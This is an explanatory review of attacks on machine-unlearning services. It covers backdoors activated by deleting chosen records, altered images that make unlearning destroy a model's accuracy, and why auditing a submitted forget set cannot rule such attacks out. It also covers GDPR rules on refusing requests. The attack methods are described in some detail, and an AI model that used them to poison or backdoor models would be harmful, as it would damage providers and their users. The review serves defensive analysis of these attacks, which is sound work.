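# Can inspecting a submitted forget set rule out stealthy attacks on machine unlearning?

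## Unlearning requests and what an audit of them can see

Machine unlearning removes the influence of selected training data from a trained machine-learning model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015. Deleting a record from storage is not enough because the record has already influenced the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and someone who queries the model can often recover traces of it. People ask for unlearning because the data are private, wrong or out of date, or because they hold the copyright.

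An unlearning request usually comes with a forget set, the records or texts that the requester wants the model to unlearn. The provider, the organisation that runs the model, then updates the model based on that set, and the update affects everyone who uses it. A malicious requester can carefully compose a forget set so that the update lowers the model's accuracy or plants behaviour to exploit later. A natural precaution is for the provider to inspect the forget set before acting on it. How well this works depends on how unlearning works and on what else the inspector can examine.

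### From request to updated model

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, a survey of the field, divide the life of an unlearning service into a training phase, an unlearning phase and the period of use that follows. In training, contributors supply data $D$, and the provider runs a training algorithm $A$ on them to obtain a model $f_0 = A(D)$. Later a requester submits a forget set $D_f$. The rest of the training data, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, is the retain set, and it should keep its influence on the model. The provider runs an unlearning procedure $U$, which takes the model and the forget set (and in many designs the retain set too) and returns a new model:

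$$f_u = U(f_0, D_f, D_r)$$

The provider then deploys $f_u$ in place of $f_0$. In a busy service the phases overlap, and people keep querying the model while deletion requests come in.

The setup is more complicated for language models, because the original training corpus is often unavailable by the time a request arrives. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user submits texts containing the information to remove and the provider adds general-purpose text, such as Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Some designs also include a neighbour set, which is text on closely related matters that the request does not cover. It is meant to limit collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or accuracy on things that nobody asked the model to unlearn.

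All these definitions assume that $D_f$ is a subset of $D$. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearn and Burn* that researchers rarely ask what happens when it is not. The procedure $U$ runs on whatever records the provider gives it, so it processes a record that was altered or never appeared in the training data just as it would a genuine one.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

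Unlearning is judged against the model that the provider would have had without the forget set, $f^* = A(D_r)$. Exact unlearning produces that model or, since training involves randomness, a model from the same probability distribution. The simplest exact method is to retrain from scratch on the retain set. As Huang and colleagues note, this requires the provider to keep a complete copy of the training data and repeat the training, which is prohibitive for large neural networks. Other exact methods need less computation. A provider can split the training data into shards and train a separate component on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only the components whose shards contained the deleted records. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) observes that sharding reduces the computation needed for deletion but makes the model somewhat less useful,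 and that other exact schemes work only for simple models.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing parameters so that the model resembles a retrained one, without retraining. Some approximate methods come with a proof of how close the resemblance is. An algorithm offers $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified unlearning if, for every forget set within the training data and every set $S$ of possible models,

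$$\Pr[f_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\bar f \in S] + \delta$$

and the same inequality holds with $f_u$ and $\bar f$ exchanged, where $\bar f$ is a reference model computed from the retain set alone. With both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero, no test could tell the two apart. The words "within the training data" matter for what follows, because the certificate makes no promise about altered records. It is also hard to come by: most such proofs require convex loss functions, which deep networks do not have, and only a handful of recent methods manage without them.

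The usual unlearning methods for large models are therefore heuristics based on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a record. For an input $x$ with correct output $y$, the loss is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to $y$. Let $L_{\text{forget}}$ and $L_{\text{retain}}$ be the average loss on the forget set and the retain set.

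Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, adjusting the parameters step by step so that the model gets worse at the forget set:

$$\max_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

The loss has no upper limit, so the objective does not define a stopping point, and the updates change parameters that the rest of the model's knowledge also depends on.

Gradient ascent with a retain term pushes the loss up on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set:

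$$\min_\theta \; -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

A common variant replaces $L_{\text{retain}}$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's output probabilities on the retain set differ from the old model's.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats each answer in the forget set as a response to avoid, and it penalises the new model for giving that answer as much probability as the original model, with parameters $\theta_0$, did:

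$$\min_\theta \; \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f} \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. As the probability of an answer falls, the expression approaches zero and the pressure to lower that probability further fades, which does not happen with gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, when an answer's probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value, the pressure is about 2% of what it was at the start.

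All of these methods can damage knowledge the model should keep, even when the requester is honest. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model learns about fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them. On the largest forget set, ten of the eleven failed the test for keeping the remaining knowledge, including NPO and gradient ascent with and without a retain term. So a provider who sees performance drop after an update cannot infer malice from the drop alone.

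### Who may attack, and to what end

A requester who contributed to the training data has exact copies of those records, and may have chosen them with a later deletion in mind. This requester can submit a clean deletion, a request that contains only genuine, unaltered and correctly labelled records. A requester who contributed nothing has to copy or invent records, and depends on the provider not checking where they came from. Huang and colleagues mainly study an attacker who owns some of the training data, but they report that the attack remains very effective without that access. They also vary what the attacker knows about the model, from all its parameters to only its loss on chosen examples. Liu and colleagues also consider people who only use the finished model, and note that attackers generally grow stronger as they combine the roles of contributor, requester and user.

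An attacker's simplest aim is to reduce the model's overall accuracy. An attacker may prefer to damage one class or subject, for instance so that a face-recognition system misidentifies a particular person. Another aim is to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen, and then gives the attacker's chosen output. An attacker may also want to learn about other people's data. A user who can query the model both before and after an update can compare the answers to infer information about records that someone else had removed. Li and colleagues mention a more straightforward abuse, in which the forget set contains other users' data and the provider erases data that its owners wanted to keep.

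An ordinary accuracy test would reveal general damage to the model, but it would probably miss a backdoor because the test inputs lack the trigger. An attacker who compares two versions of the model to extract private information may not harm the model. "Safe to accept" therefore means something different for each attack aim, and an auditor has to say which aim the check is meant to rule out.

### Three audits with different information

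The word "audit" covers checks that differ greatly in what the auditor gets to look at.

| Check | What the auditor has | What the auditor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-set audit | The submitted forget set | Do these records look ordinary, consistent and correctly labelled? |
| Provenance check | The forget set and the stored training records | Did these records enter training in exactly this form, and did this requester supply them? |
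| Contextual audit | The forget set, the model and the requester's history | What would the model lose or gain by unlearning these records, and how do they fit with the requester's earlier uploads and requests? |

A forget-set audit takes the least effort of these checks, and it is the only one an outside reviewer can do with just the request. It can catch nonsense, visible tampering and records that are plainly about someone other than the requester. Li and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Arazzi and others, warn that it "may be insufficient to rule out stealthy attacks".

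Liu and colleagues list provenance checks among the defences, as a way to ensure that the records in a request exist in the training dataset. Such a check requires an archive of that dataset. A provider who kept no copy can instead use membership inference, which estimates from the model's behaviour the probability that a given record was in its training data. Even a perfect match with an archive confirms only that a record came from the training data. It doesn't show why the requester wants the record removed or what its removal will do.

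In a contextual audit, the provider can run the unlearning on a copy of the model and test the result before release, or monitor the model for anomalies during the update, another defence in the survey. The provider can also check who is making the request and what that person contributed or requested before. These checks require a trial run for each request and stored information about requesters. Storing that information is in tension with the purpose of a service meant to protect privacy.

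An auditor with more information can ignore the extra information, so in principle the richer checks can do anything a forget-set audit can. The reverse does not hold, so a proof that no forget-set audit can rule out some attack would leave open whether a check using an archive or a trial run could.

### Auditing a request or verifying a deletion

Much of the 2025 and 2026 literature on "unlearning auditing" concerns a different problem, in which the provider is under suspicion. The provider claims to have carried out a user's deletion request, and someone wants evidence that it did.

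Sarmasarkar and colleagues test the unlearning algorithm with an auditor that trains a model many times. In each run, the auditor includes a random half of a pool of data batches in training, then has the algorithm unlearn them. The other half is never used in training. The auditor then guesses from the final model which batches were unlearned and which were never used. If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses would be right about half the time, and accuracy reliably above that gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. On image data and Shakespeare's text, the bounds were very small for algorithms with a formal certificate but frequently exceeded 50 to 60 for heuristic methods, including ascent on the forget set. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 lets two probabilities differ by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is effectively no guarantee.

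Tiwary and colleagues ask what evidence a provider can offer about a particular request. For each answer they compute the average fall in log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) between the original and the updated model:

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_u}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

where $A$ is the set of token positions in the answer and $\theta_u$ the updated parameters. If deletion had a measurable effect, $G$ should be large on the forget set and near zero on the retain set. They score the separation by AUROC, which in this case is the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set example shows a larger fall than a randomly chosen retained one; 0.5 is chance. Evidence of this kind still comes from the provider. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, take up the case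 of a dishonest one. They show that a provider can make a model's outputs look as if unlearning had happened while the internal representations stay as they were, with average success rates of 97% or more against verifiers that look only at outputs. They propose comparing the internal representations instead.

These results are useful, but they don't bear on whether the provider should have accepted the request. Suppose a forget set consists of genuine records whose removal harms the model. A provider who retrains from scratch without them has unlearned them perfectly, with $\varepsilon$ at zero, and has also done the damage the attacker wanted. A deletion verifier would pass the update. A provider can also cheat when carrying out a harmless request. Deletion audits guard against the provider and request audits guard against the requester, so success at one is no evidence of success at the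 other.

### What the GDPR lets a provider ask or refuse

Papers on unlearning commonly cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) as a reason providers must handle deletion requests. The law also limits how suspicious a provider may be of those requests.

Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* gives people the right to have personal data about them erased without undue delay by the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The right applies on any of six grounds, including that the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose, that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains, or that the processing was unlawful. Article 17(3) lists exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health,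 archiving and research, and legal claims. It makes no exception for damage to the controller's product. The article doesn't mention trained models or forget sets, so how much unlearning it requires is a matter of interpretation.

The right has limits that help a provider. It covers only data about the person who asks, so nobody can use it to remove a stranger's records or text that concerns no identifiable person. Arguably, it also does not cover an altered record that the provider never held. A provenance check is consistent with this reading.

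Article 12(6) allows a controller with "reasonable doubts" about a requester's identity to ask for more information to confirm it. The wording covers only identity, so it gives the controller no general right to question motives. Article 12(2) covers cases where the controller cannot tell whose data it holds, which may well happen with text collected from the web. The controller may then decline to act if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person.

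The controller's main power to refuse comes from Article 12(5). Requests are free, but if they are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because they are repetitive, the controller may charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act. The controller must prove that the request meets this standard. The European Commission's example is a person who obtained all their data a month ago and now files the same request again. Articles 12(3) and 12(4) give the controller one month to report what it has done or explain why it has not acted, with up to two further months for complex or numerous requests. If an automated detector found a forget set "unusual", the provider would have grounds to look closer, but the finding would hardly prove that the request is manifestly unfounded.

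On 19 March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on abusive requests in a case about Brillen Rottler, a German optical company that had refused to show a man the data he had entered in a form on its website. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*, a controller may refuse an access request whose sole purpose is to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive* adds that even a first data subject access request (DSAR) can count as excessive if the controller demonstrates abusive intent, and that intent matters more than the number of requests. The relevant circumstances include the person's conduct and the time between providing the data and requesting access. The judgment concerned access, but Article 12(5) of the GDPR applies the same test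 to erasure. If courts extend this reasoning to erasure, the evidence for refusing a malicious unlearning request lies largely in the requester's history, which a forget-set audit does not examine.

EU governments want to write something like this into law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a request could count as excessive if the controller can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example where someone files many near-identical requests solely to harm the controller. This nearly describes an attack through unlearning, although the example would not cover a single well-chosen forget set. The text was still a proposal in late November. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported then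 that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its own position.

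## The argument that the forget set alone is not enough

### Where the claim comes from

Li and colleagues warned in April 2026, while reviewing earlier work, that a forget-set audit "may be insufficient". Their introduction goes further and calls externally submitted forget sets "inherently hard to audit". The provider has to establish that the requester is authorised and that the request has the right scope, and a set that looks harmless can still carry a backdoor. Li and colleagues use these difficulties to motivate a different kind of request, in which the user names a subject and supplies no texts. Their experiments measure how well unlearning works with such requests, but do not test an audit.

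For the remark about audits, they cite *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* by Arazzi, Nocera and colleagues (2025), who designed a backdoor attack that ends with a clean deletion. In a passage on detecting anomalies in forget sets, Arazzi and colleagues say they "believe" that no defence can fully prevent such an attack. They tried existing backdoor defences, one of which, I-BAU, weakened the attack but did not fully prevent it. They did not try a forget-set audit.

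So one paper makes a hedged statement that cites a belief stated in the other, and neither paper contains a proof. The two statements also differ in scope. Arazzi and colleagues' statement covers every possible defence, but only against attacks with a clean forget set, while Li and colleagues' covers only audits of the forget set. The claim about forget-set audits has a short proof.

### The argument

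The argument has three premises.

1. Whether an update does harm depends on the model, the remaining data and the update rule as well as on the forget set.
2. A forget-set audit gives the same verdict, or the same odds of each verdict, whenever the forget set is the same.
3. The same forget set can be harmful in one situation and harmless in another.

It follows that, for a forget set of the kind described in premise 3, the audit either admits the harmful case or refuses the harmless one. An audit that decides partly at random does no better. Let $s$ stand for everything that the forget set leaves open, and let $a(D_f)$ be the probability that the audit accepts $D_f$. If $D_f$ is harmful in situation $s_1$ and harmless in situation $s_2$, then

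$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid D_f, s_1] + \Pr[\text{refuse} \mid D_f, s_2] = a(D_f) + \big(1 - a(D_f)\big) = 1$$

The two error rates add up to 1 whatever the audit does, even if it tosses a coin or accepts everything. A more careful reviewer or a better detector can change $a(D_f)$, but this lowers one error rate only by raising the other by the same amount.

Premise 2 holds by definition. It covers human reviewers, fixed rules and detectors trained on past attacks, as long as each decides from the submitted set alone.

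Premise 1 follows from how unlearning works, since the procedure $U$ takes the current model and often the retain set as inputs along with the forget set. *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, tests an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. The attacker contributes only genuine images and later chooses which of them to withdraw, along with a matching trigger, with a particular unlearning method in mind. When the provider used that method, the model assigned between 81% and 88% of inputs with the trigger to the attacker's class. When the provider used a different one, the figure was between 68% and 78%. The harm therefore varies with the update rule, which supports premise 1. But the attack worked under all three methods tested, so the result doesn't establish premise 3.

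In language models, the harm also depends on how the particular model represents information. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, study requests to remove an entity such as a person or a brand. A model's internal representations of two entities can overlap even if the entities have no obvious connection, and unlearning one can then damage the other. To find overlaps, they put both entities into the same template sentences and compare the model's internal activations layer by layer. Two entities count as overlapping if the similarity reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. A reviewer who has only the names in the request cannot compute this similarity. They write that the provider has to honour the request, yet "nothing in it reveals the harm".

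Li, Zhu and colleagues add that honest users can cause the same damage by accident, so "harmful" in the argument refers to the update's effect, regardless of the requester's intent. They also assume that the provider may not refuse a legitimate request. This fixes $a(D_f)$ at 1 for every legitimate forget set, so the provider accepts the harmful ones too.

### A proof with five records

A simple nearest-neighbour classifier is enough to prove premise 3. It stores its training records and labels a new input by a majority vote of the labels of the $k$ stored records closest to it. Suppose $k = 3$, there are two classes, A and B, and the correct label for a query is B.

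Suppose the attacker has contributed the four records nearest to the query. The two nearest are genuine and correctly labelled B. The next two are poison, which the attacker has labelled A although their correct label is B. The fifth is someone else's record, labelled B. Now suppose a second training set contains the same five records, all correctly labelled. In both cases, the requester asks the provider to delete the two nearest records.

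| Training data | Labels, nearest first | Vote before deletion | Labels after deletion | Vote after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | B, B, A, A, B | B, by 2 to 1 | A, A, B | A, by 2 to 1 |
| Clean | B, B, B, B, B | B, by 3 to 0 | B, B, B | B, by 3 to 0 |

The forget set is byte-for-byte identical in both rows. It consists of two genuine, correctly labelled records that the requester contributed. Deleting them makes the classifier give the wrong answer when the data is poisoned, but has no important effect when the data is clean. A forget-set audit has to treat the two requests alike, so it either gets at least one of them wrong or splits the error between them.

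The unlearning in this example is exact, because deleting a stored record leaves the classifier that the provider would have built without it, so better unlearning would not help. The damage comes from the remaining poison, which the genuine records outvoted before the deletion.

The example so far shows an error on one query. It becomes a backdoor if only inputs with a trigger fall in this neighbourhood.

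The forget set does not have to be unusual either. For any record labelled B, the query can be placed at exactly the same point, which makes that record the nearest neighbour. If the next three neighbours are labelled B, A and A, the vote is B before the deletion and A after it. If all three are labelled B, the vote stays at B. (For a larger forget set, the three neighbours have to be closer to the query than the set's other records.) Deleting any record could therefore do harm, so an auditor who refused every forget set that is harmful in some possible situation would have to refuse every request.

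This situation is possible but not necessarily likely. Someone must have planted the mislabelled records, and the number required grows with $k$, the number of neighbours that vote. For odd $k$, the situation requires $(k+1)/2$ poison records near the query and as many genuine records closer to it, for a total of four contributed records when $k = 3$ and sixteen when $k = 15$.

The example doesn't show how easy such an attack would be against a neural network, because neural networks do not take votes among stored records. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) describes the same pattern in deep networks. The attacker adds poison samples to the training data together with "mitigation samples" that keep the backdoor hidden, and later asks the provider to delete the mitigation samples. The attack success rate was low before the deletions and rose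 significantly afterwards. This happened with exact unlearning, both with and without sharding.

An older argument about unlearning has the same form. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, asked whether a provider could prove a deletion from the model's parameters. Training proceeds in small steps, each of which uses the average gradient over a small batch of records. They found that they could often replace a batch containing the deleted record with one that lacks it but has nearly the same average gradient. Training with or without the record could therefore produce the same model, up to a small numerical error, so inspecting the parameters cannot show whether the record was used. Thudi and colleagues concluded that an auditor has to examine the procedure that produced the model.

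### Auditors who know more

One objection is that real auditors always have more than the forget set. A provider has the model, often has an archive of the training data, and usually knows something about the requester's account. Premise 2 does fail for any check that uses such information, but the information helps only if it differs between the harmful case and the harmless one.

A list of fingerprints of the training records does not distinguish the two cases in the five-record example, because both deleted records are on the list in each case. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a provider who keeps such a list as hashes (short codes computed from each record) and who may also run automatic detectors for poisoned data. The attacker contributes a few records that pack in information from many others, and later asks for their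 deletion. The hashes match because the attacker has not altered the records. The detectors label them benign because these records improve the model during training. Unlearning them, at no more than 1% of the training data, lowered accuracy by up to 50%. Ma and colleagues tested approximate unlearning methods, so some of this damage may come from the methods themselves.

A provider that checks forget sets against the training data may also have to choose between accepting harmful requests and refusing honest ones. Huang and colleagues tested six ways of verifying submitted images when the attacker had slightly altered genuine ones. None filtered out the malicious requests without severely impairing the provider's ability to handle honest ones.

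An auditor with the whole archive could notice the A's next to the two deleted records in the example, but could not tell from the archive whether those A's are poison. Suppose they are correct, the right answer for the query is also A, and the classifier has been getting it wrong. The archive and the request are the same as in the poisoned case, but the deletion now corrects an error. The argument therefore also applies to an auditor who can read every training record but does not know which labels are true.

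Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reach a similar conclusion about training data in general. They argue that, without assumptions about how the data are structured, nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards "cat". A correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat is a plausible training image, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball" because of what the ordinary training images for that class look like.

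With more information, an auditor can still determine whether a request is an attack. In the five-record example, an auditor who knew the true labels of the neighbouring records would see the problem. An auditor could also find it by running the deletion on a copy of the classifier and testing the right query, but would have to guess which query the attacker chose. The argument gives a provider a reason to collect such evidence, and does not apply to audits that use it.

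### Ruling out attacks and making them harder

"Rule out" is also arguably too strict a standard. People want spam filters even though they miss some spam. Similarly, an audit that stopped nine out of ten malicious requests would be useful even if it couldn't guarantee stopping the rest.

The premises say nothing about how often attackers submit forget sets that an honest person might also have submitted. A standard result from hypothesis testing does. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of honest forget sets and $Q$ that of malicious ones. For every forget-set audit,

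$$\Pr_{Q}[\text{accept}] + \Pr_{P}[\text{refuse}] \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If attackers can get what they want with forget sets that follow the honest distribution exactly, the errors again add up to at least 1, and no detector has an AUROC above 0.5. If the distance is 0.6, the errors add up to at least 0.4, so an audit might miss 30% of the attacks while refusing 10% of the honest requests.

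The practical usefulness of an audit therefore depends on how much an attacker must sacrifice to look honest, which can be considerable. In one experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the attacker owned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data and withdrew 2.1% of the whole set, about 1,050 images. The model then assigned 72.3% of inputs with the trigger to the attacker's class, compared with 1.8% when the same number of randomly chosen images was withdrawn and a random trigger was used. A request to delete a thousand images at once is likely to attract attention. The attacker can aim for a smaller request, since the method for choosing the images includes a penalty on their number, but the attack success rate fell as Liu, Wang and colleagues raised the weight of that penalty. A limit on the size of requests would thus force this attacker to accept a weaker attack or spread the deletions over several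 requests. The attack with mitigation samples already uses a series of requests to expose the backdoor gradually. To enforce a limit on the total, the provider would have to record who has requested which deletions, which goes beyond a forget-set audit.

Repeated attempts also weaken an audit. If it catches 90% of malicious forget sets and an attacker submits several different ones, each with an independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes exceeds one half by the seventh attempt. A provider can prevent this by suspending an account after the first refusal, unless the attacker can easily open another.

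Some checks on requests seem to work well against particular attacks. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* proposes two defences that test the samples in a request, and reports that both are effective at recognising mitigation samples. This is compatible with the argument, because mitigation samples are made for a purpose, and a test can succeed if that purpose leaves traces in the samples or in the model's response to them. The two genuine B's in the five-record example would leave no such trace in the forget set.

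A forget-set audit can rule out a class of attacks if the class is defined by a visible property of the forget set and the audit reliably tests for that property. For example, a provider who never accepts more than ten records in a request rules out every attack that needs eleven or more in one request. A provider who checks every label correctly rules out attacks that rely on mislabelled records in the forget set. No forget-set audit can rule out a class defined by its effect, such as "requests that activate a backdoor", because the effect depends on things outside the forget set.

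Guarantees about training data have similar limits. Khaddaj and colleagues describe certified defences which ensure that no attacker can succeed by changing up to a fixed number of training records, but that number is limited if the model is to stay competitive in accuracy. Other defences depend on assumptions that an informed attacker can violate. For example, some look for poisoned records that stand apart from clean ones in a network's internal representations, and an attacker who knows this can craft records that do not. An attacker who knows which attacks a forget-set audit rules out can likewise choose a different one. Ruling out some attacks is most useful when the remaining ones are hard to carry out, for instance because the attacker must have contributed to the training data long before making the request.

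## Altered records and the attempt to match them with the training data

The usual definitions of unlearning assume that the records in a forget set match the training data, as does the formal setup in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* from November 2026. An attacker who submits altered or invented records instead can ruin a model with as few as ten images. Several obvious ways of checking for a match fail, even though a provider can compare the submission with its training data and so ought to find such records easy to refuse.

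### Over-unlearning

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, considered a cloud company that runs a model for the developer who trained it. The company holds no training data, partly because users may not want it to and partly because storing personal data brings legal duties. People who contributed data can upload records for the company to unlearn. The company can check whether the submitted images look normal and whether their labels match the model's predictions, but it cannot compare the images with the originals.

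The attacker alters the images so that unlearning them makes the model lose more than unlearning the originals would. Hu and colleagues call this over-unlearning. Their simplest method mixes each image with one from another class. On CIFAR-10, unlearning 2,000 aeroplanes mixed with cats lowered accuracy on cats by up to 8.1 percentage points more than unlearning plain aeroplanes did. On two harder datasets the mixing had no effect.

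A better method moves each image towards the model's decision boundary, where a slight change in the input changes the predicted class. Hu and colleagues reasoned that the model learns more from borderline images, so unlearning them does more damage. The CIFAR-10 model classified 87.8% of aeroplanes correctly at the start and 81.7% after unlearning 400 genuine aeroplane images. Its accuracy on aeroplanes fell to about 29.5% after unlearning 400 altered images, and to about 2% after 2,000. The attacker could also influence which wrong class the model predicted. The model classified 5 of 878 test aeroplanes as cats after a genuine request to unlearn 2,000 images, compared with 378 after a malicious request of the same size. The alterations were hard to see. However, most of the damage was limited to one class, and overall accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, fell by less than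 one percentage point.

### Choosing changes by their effect after unlearning

Hu and colleagues' attacker looks at the current model and guesses which images will do harm. The attacker in Huang and colleagues' work calculates it. In the notation used above, with $X'$ for the altered images, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{X'} \; L_{\text{retain}}\big(U(f_0, X', D_r)\big)$$

The attacker simulates the unlearning, measures the updated model's loss on the data it was meant to retain, and alters the submitted images to increase that loss, leaving their labels unchanged. Because the gradient ascent update is differentiable, an attacker with full access to the model can calculate how each pixel affects the final loss. The altered images harm the model produced when the provider carries out the request, whereas long-established attacks alter an image so that an existing model misclassifies it.

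Huang and colleagues also prove that such images exist for a very simple classifier, and the proof shows how small changes add up. Each training record is a vector $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Training adds up the labelled records:

$$h = \sum_i y_i x_i$$

The classifier labels a new input by the sign of its inner product with $h$. To unlearn a record, the provider subtracts $y_i x_i$ from the sum, which leaves the same sum as training without that record. Unlearning is therefore exact for every genuine forget set.

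Now suppose the attacker submits $m$ records and shifts each by a small distance $\varepsilon$, in the direction of $h$ if its label is $+1$ and in the opposite direction if it is $-1$. The provider subtracts the genuine records and also, without knowing it, $m$ small pieces of $h$ itself. If all $n$ training records have length about 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another, $h$ has length about $\sqrt{n}$. A retained record's score, which is positive when the classifier gets it right, then falls from about 1 to about

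$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon m}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Once $m$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$, the classifier misclassifies every retained record. With 10,000 training records and shifts half as long as the records, this takes a little over 200 altered records, or about 2% of the data.

Huang and colleagues caution that the result does not directly explain what happens in neural networks. The proof also requires vectors with far more dimensions than there are records, where the classifier cannot do well on new data. Their neural networks failed after far fewer altered records, even though the unlearning method averaged over the forget set, so a larger number of records did not by itself strengthen the attack. They suspect that in a neural network a small change to the pixels can produce a much larger change in the gradient.

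### What ten to a hundred images did

The experiments used a CIFAR-10 model from a 2023 competition on unlearning and a larger model trained on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues randomly drew five forget sets each of 10, 20, 50 and 100 images from the training data and altered the images. For comparison, they had the CIFAR-10 model unlearn unaltered sets of the same sizes. Its accuracy was then 98% to 99% on the retained images and 87% to 88% on test images.

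The table shows the average drop in accuracy on retained images, in percentage points, when the provider used plain gradient ascent. An attacker with "full access" has the model's parameters, and a "loss only" attacker can see only the loss value.

| Images in the forget set | CIFAR-10, full access | CIFAR-10, loss only | ImageNet, full access | ImageNet, loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
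| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

In the worst cases with full access, test accuracy fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is worse than random guessing among the ten classes, which would be right 10% of the time. Adding a retain term to gradient ascent, in either of the two common forms, did not help. For every size of forget set, the most damaging one still lowered accuracy by at least 89 points. The attack also worked about as well when the attacker prepared the images for one of the three methods and the provider used another. In a separate test, the attacker damaged one chosen class while keeping the loss on the others below 10%.

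The loss-only results need more caution. The attacker sees the loss after unlearning each of a series of trial forget sets, which a real provider would reveal only by carrying out all those requests. The figures for CIFAR-10 also disagree. The paper's abstract gives a test accuracy of 8.5% after the loss-only attack, but the largest fall on test images in the detailed results is 38 points, which would leave the model right about half the time. In another experiment, ten images that began as random noise lowered accuracy by 67 points, oddly more than when the attack started from genuine images.

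An attacker without access to the model can train a similar one, prepare the images on it, and hope that they also work on the original. In Huang and colleagues' test, ten images prepared this way lowered the original model's accuracy by 48 points on average, but a hundred lowered it by less than 4. Small requests are the least conspicuous, and from this attacker they are also the most harmful.

All of this concerns image classifiers and unlearning by gradient ascent. A provider that retrains from scratch would not be vulnerable, because an altered image matches nothing in the training set, so the request would delete no training data. Any accuracy test before release would also detect a collapse this severe.

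### Six checks that measure distance

Huang and colleagues next gave the provider six ways to compare submitted images with the training data. A provider that cannot keep the training images can store a short code, or hash, for each one. Four of the checks use such hashes (average, difference, perceptual and wavelet), which record coarse features, such as which areas are brighter than average, so that similar images get similar codes. The fifth, LPIPS, measures how differently a trained neural network responds to two images. The sixth requires a full archive and computes the distance between images pixel by pixel. Each check accepts a submitted image if it is close enough to a stored one.

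A check against the training data cannot require an exact match, because an honest person often no longer has the original file. A phone or a website may have saved the photograph again as a JPEG, a format that discards some detail with each save, even at the highest quality. Huang and colleagues imitated honest requesters by re-encoding the training images as JPEGs of varying quality. For text, *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) similarly treats incomplete, rewritten and watermarked texts as realistic material for a request. A mismatch alone is therefore poor evidence of malice.

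When the attacker could alter the images without limit, most of the checks had an AUROC above 0.7, and LPIPS, one of the best, was highly effective. Huang and colleagues then limited the pixel distance between each altered image and its original. The attack became slightly less effective, but the AUROC of most checks fell well below 0.5, and LPIPS became the worst check.

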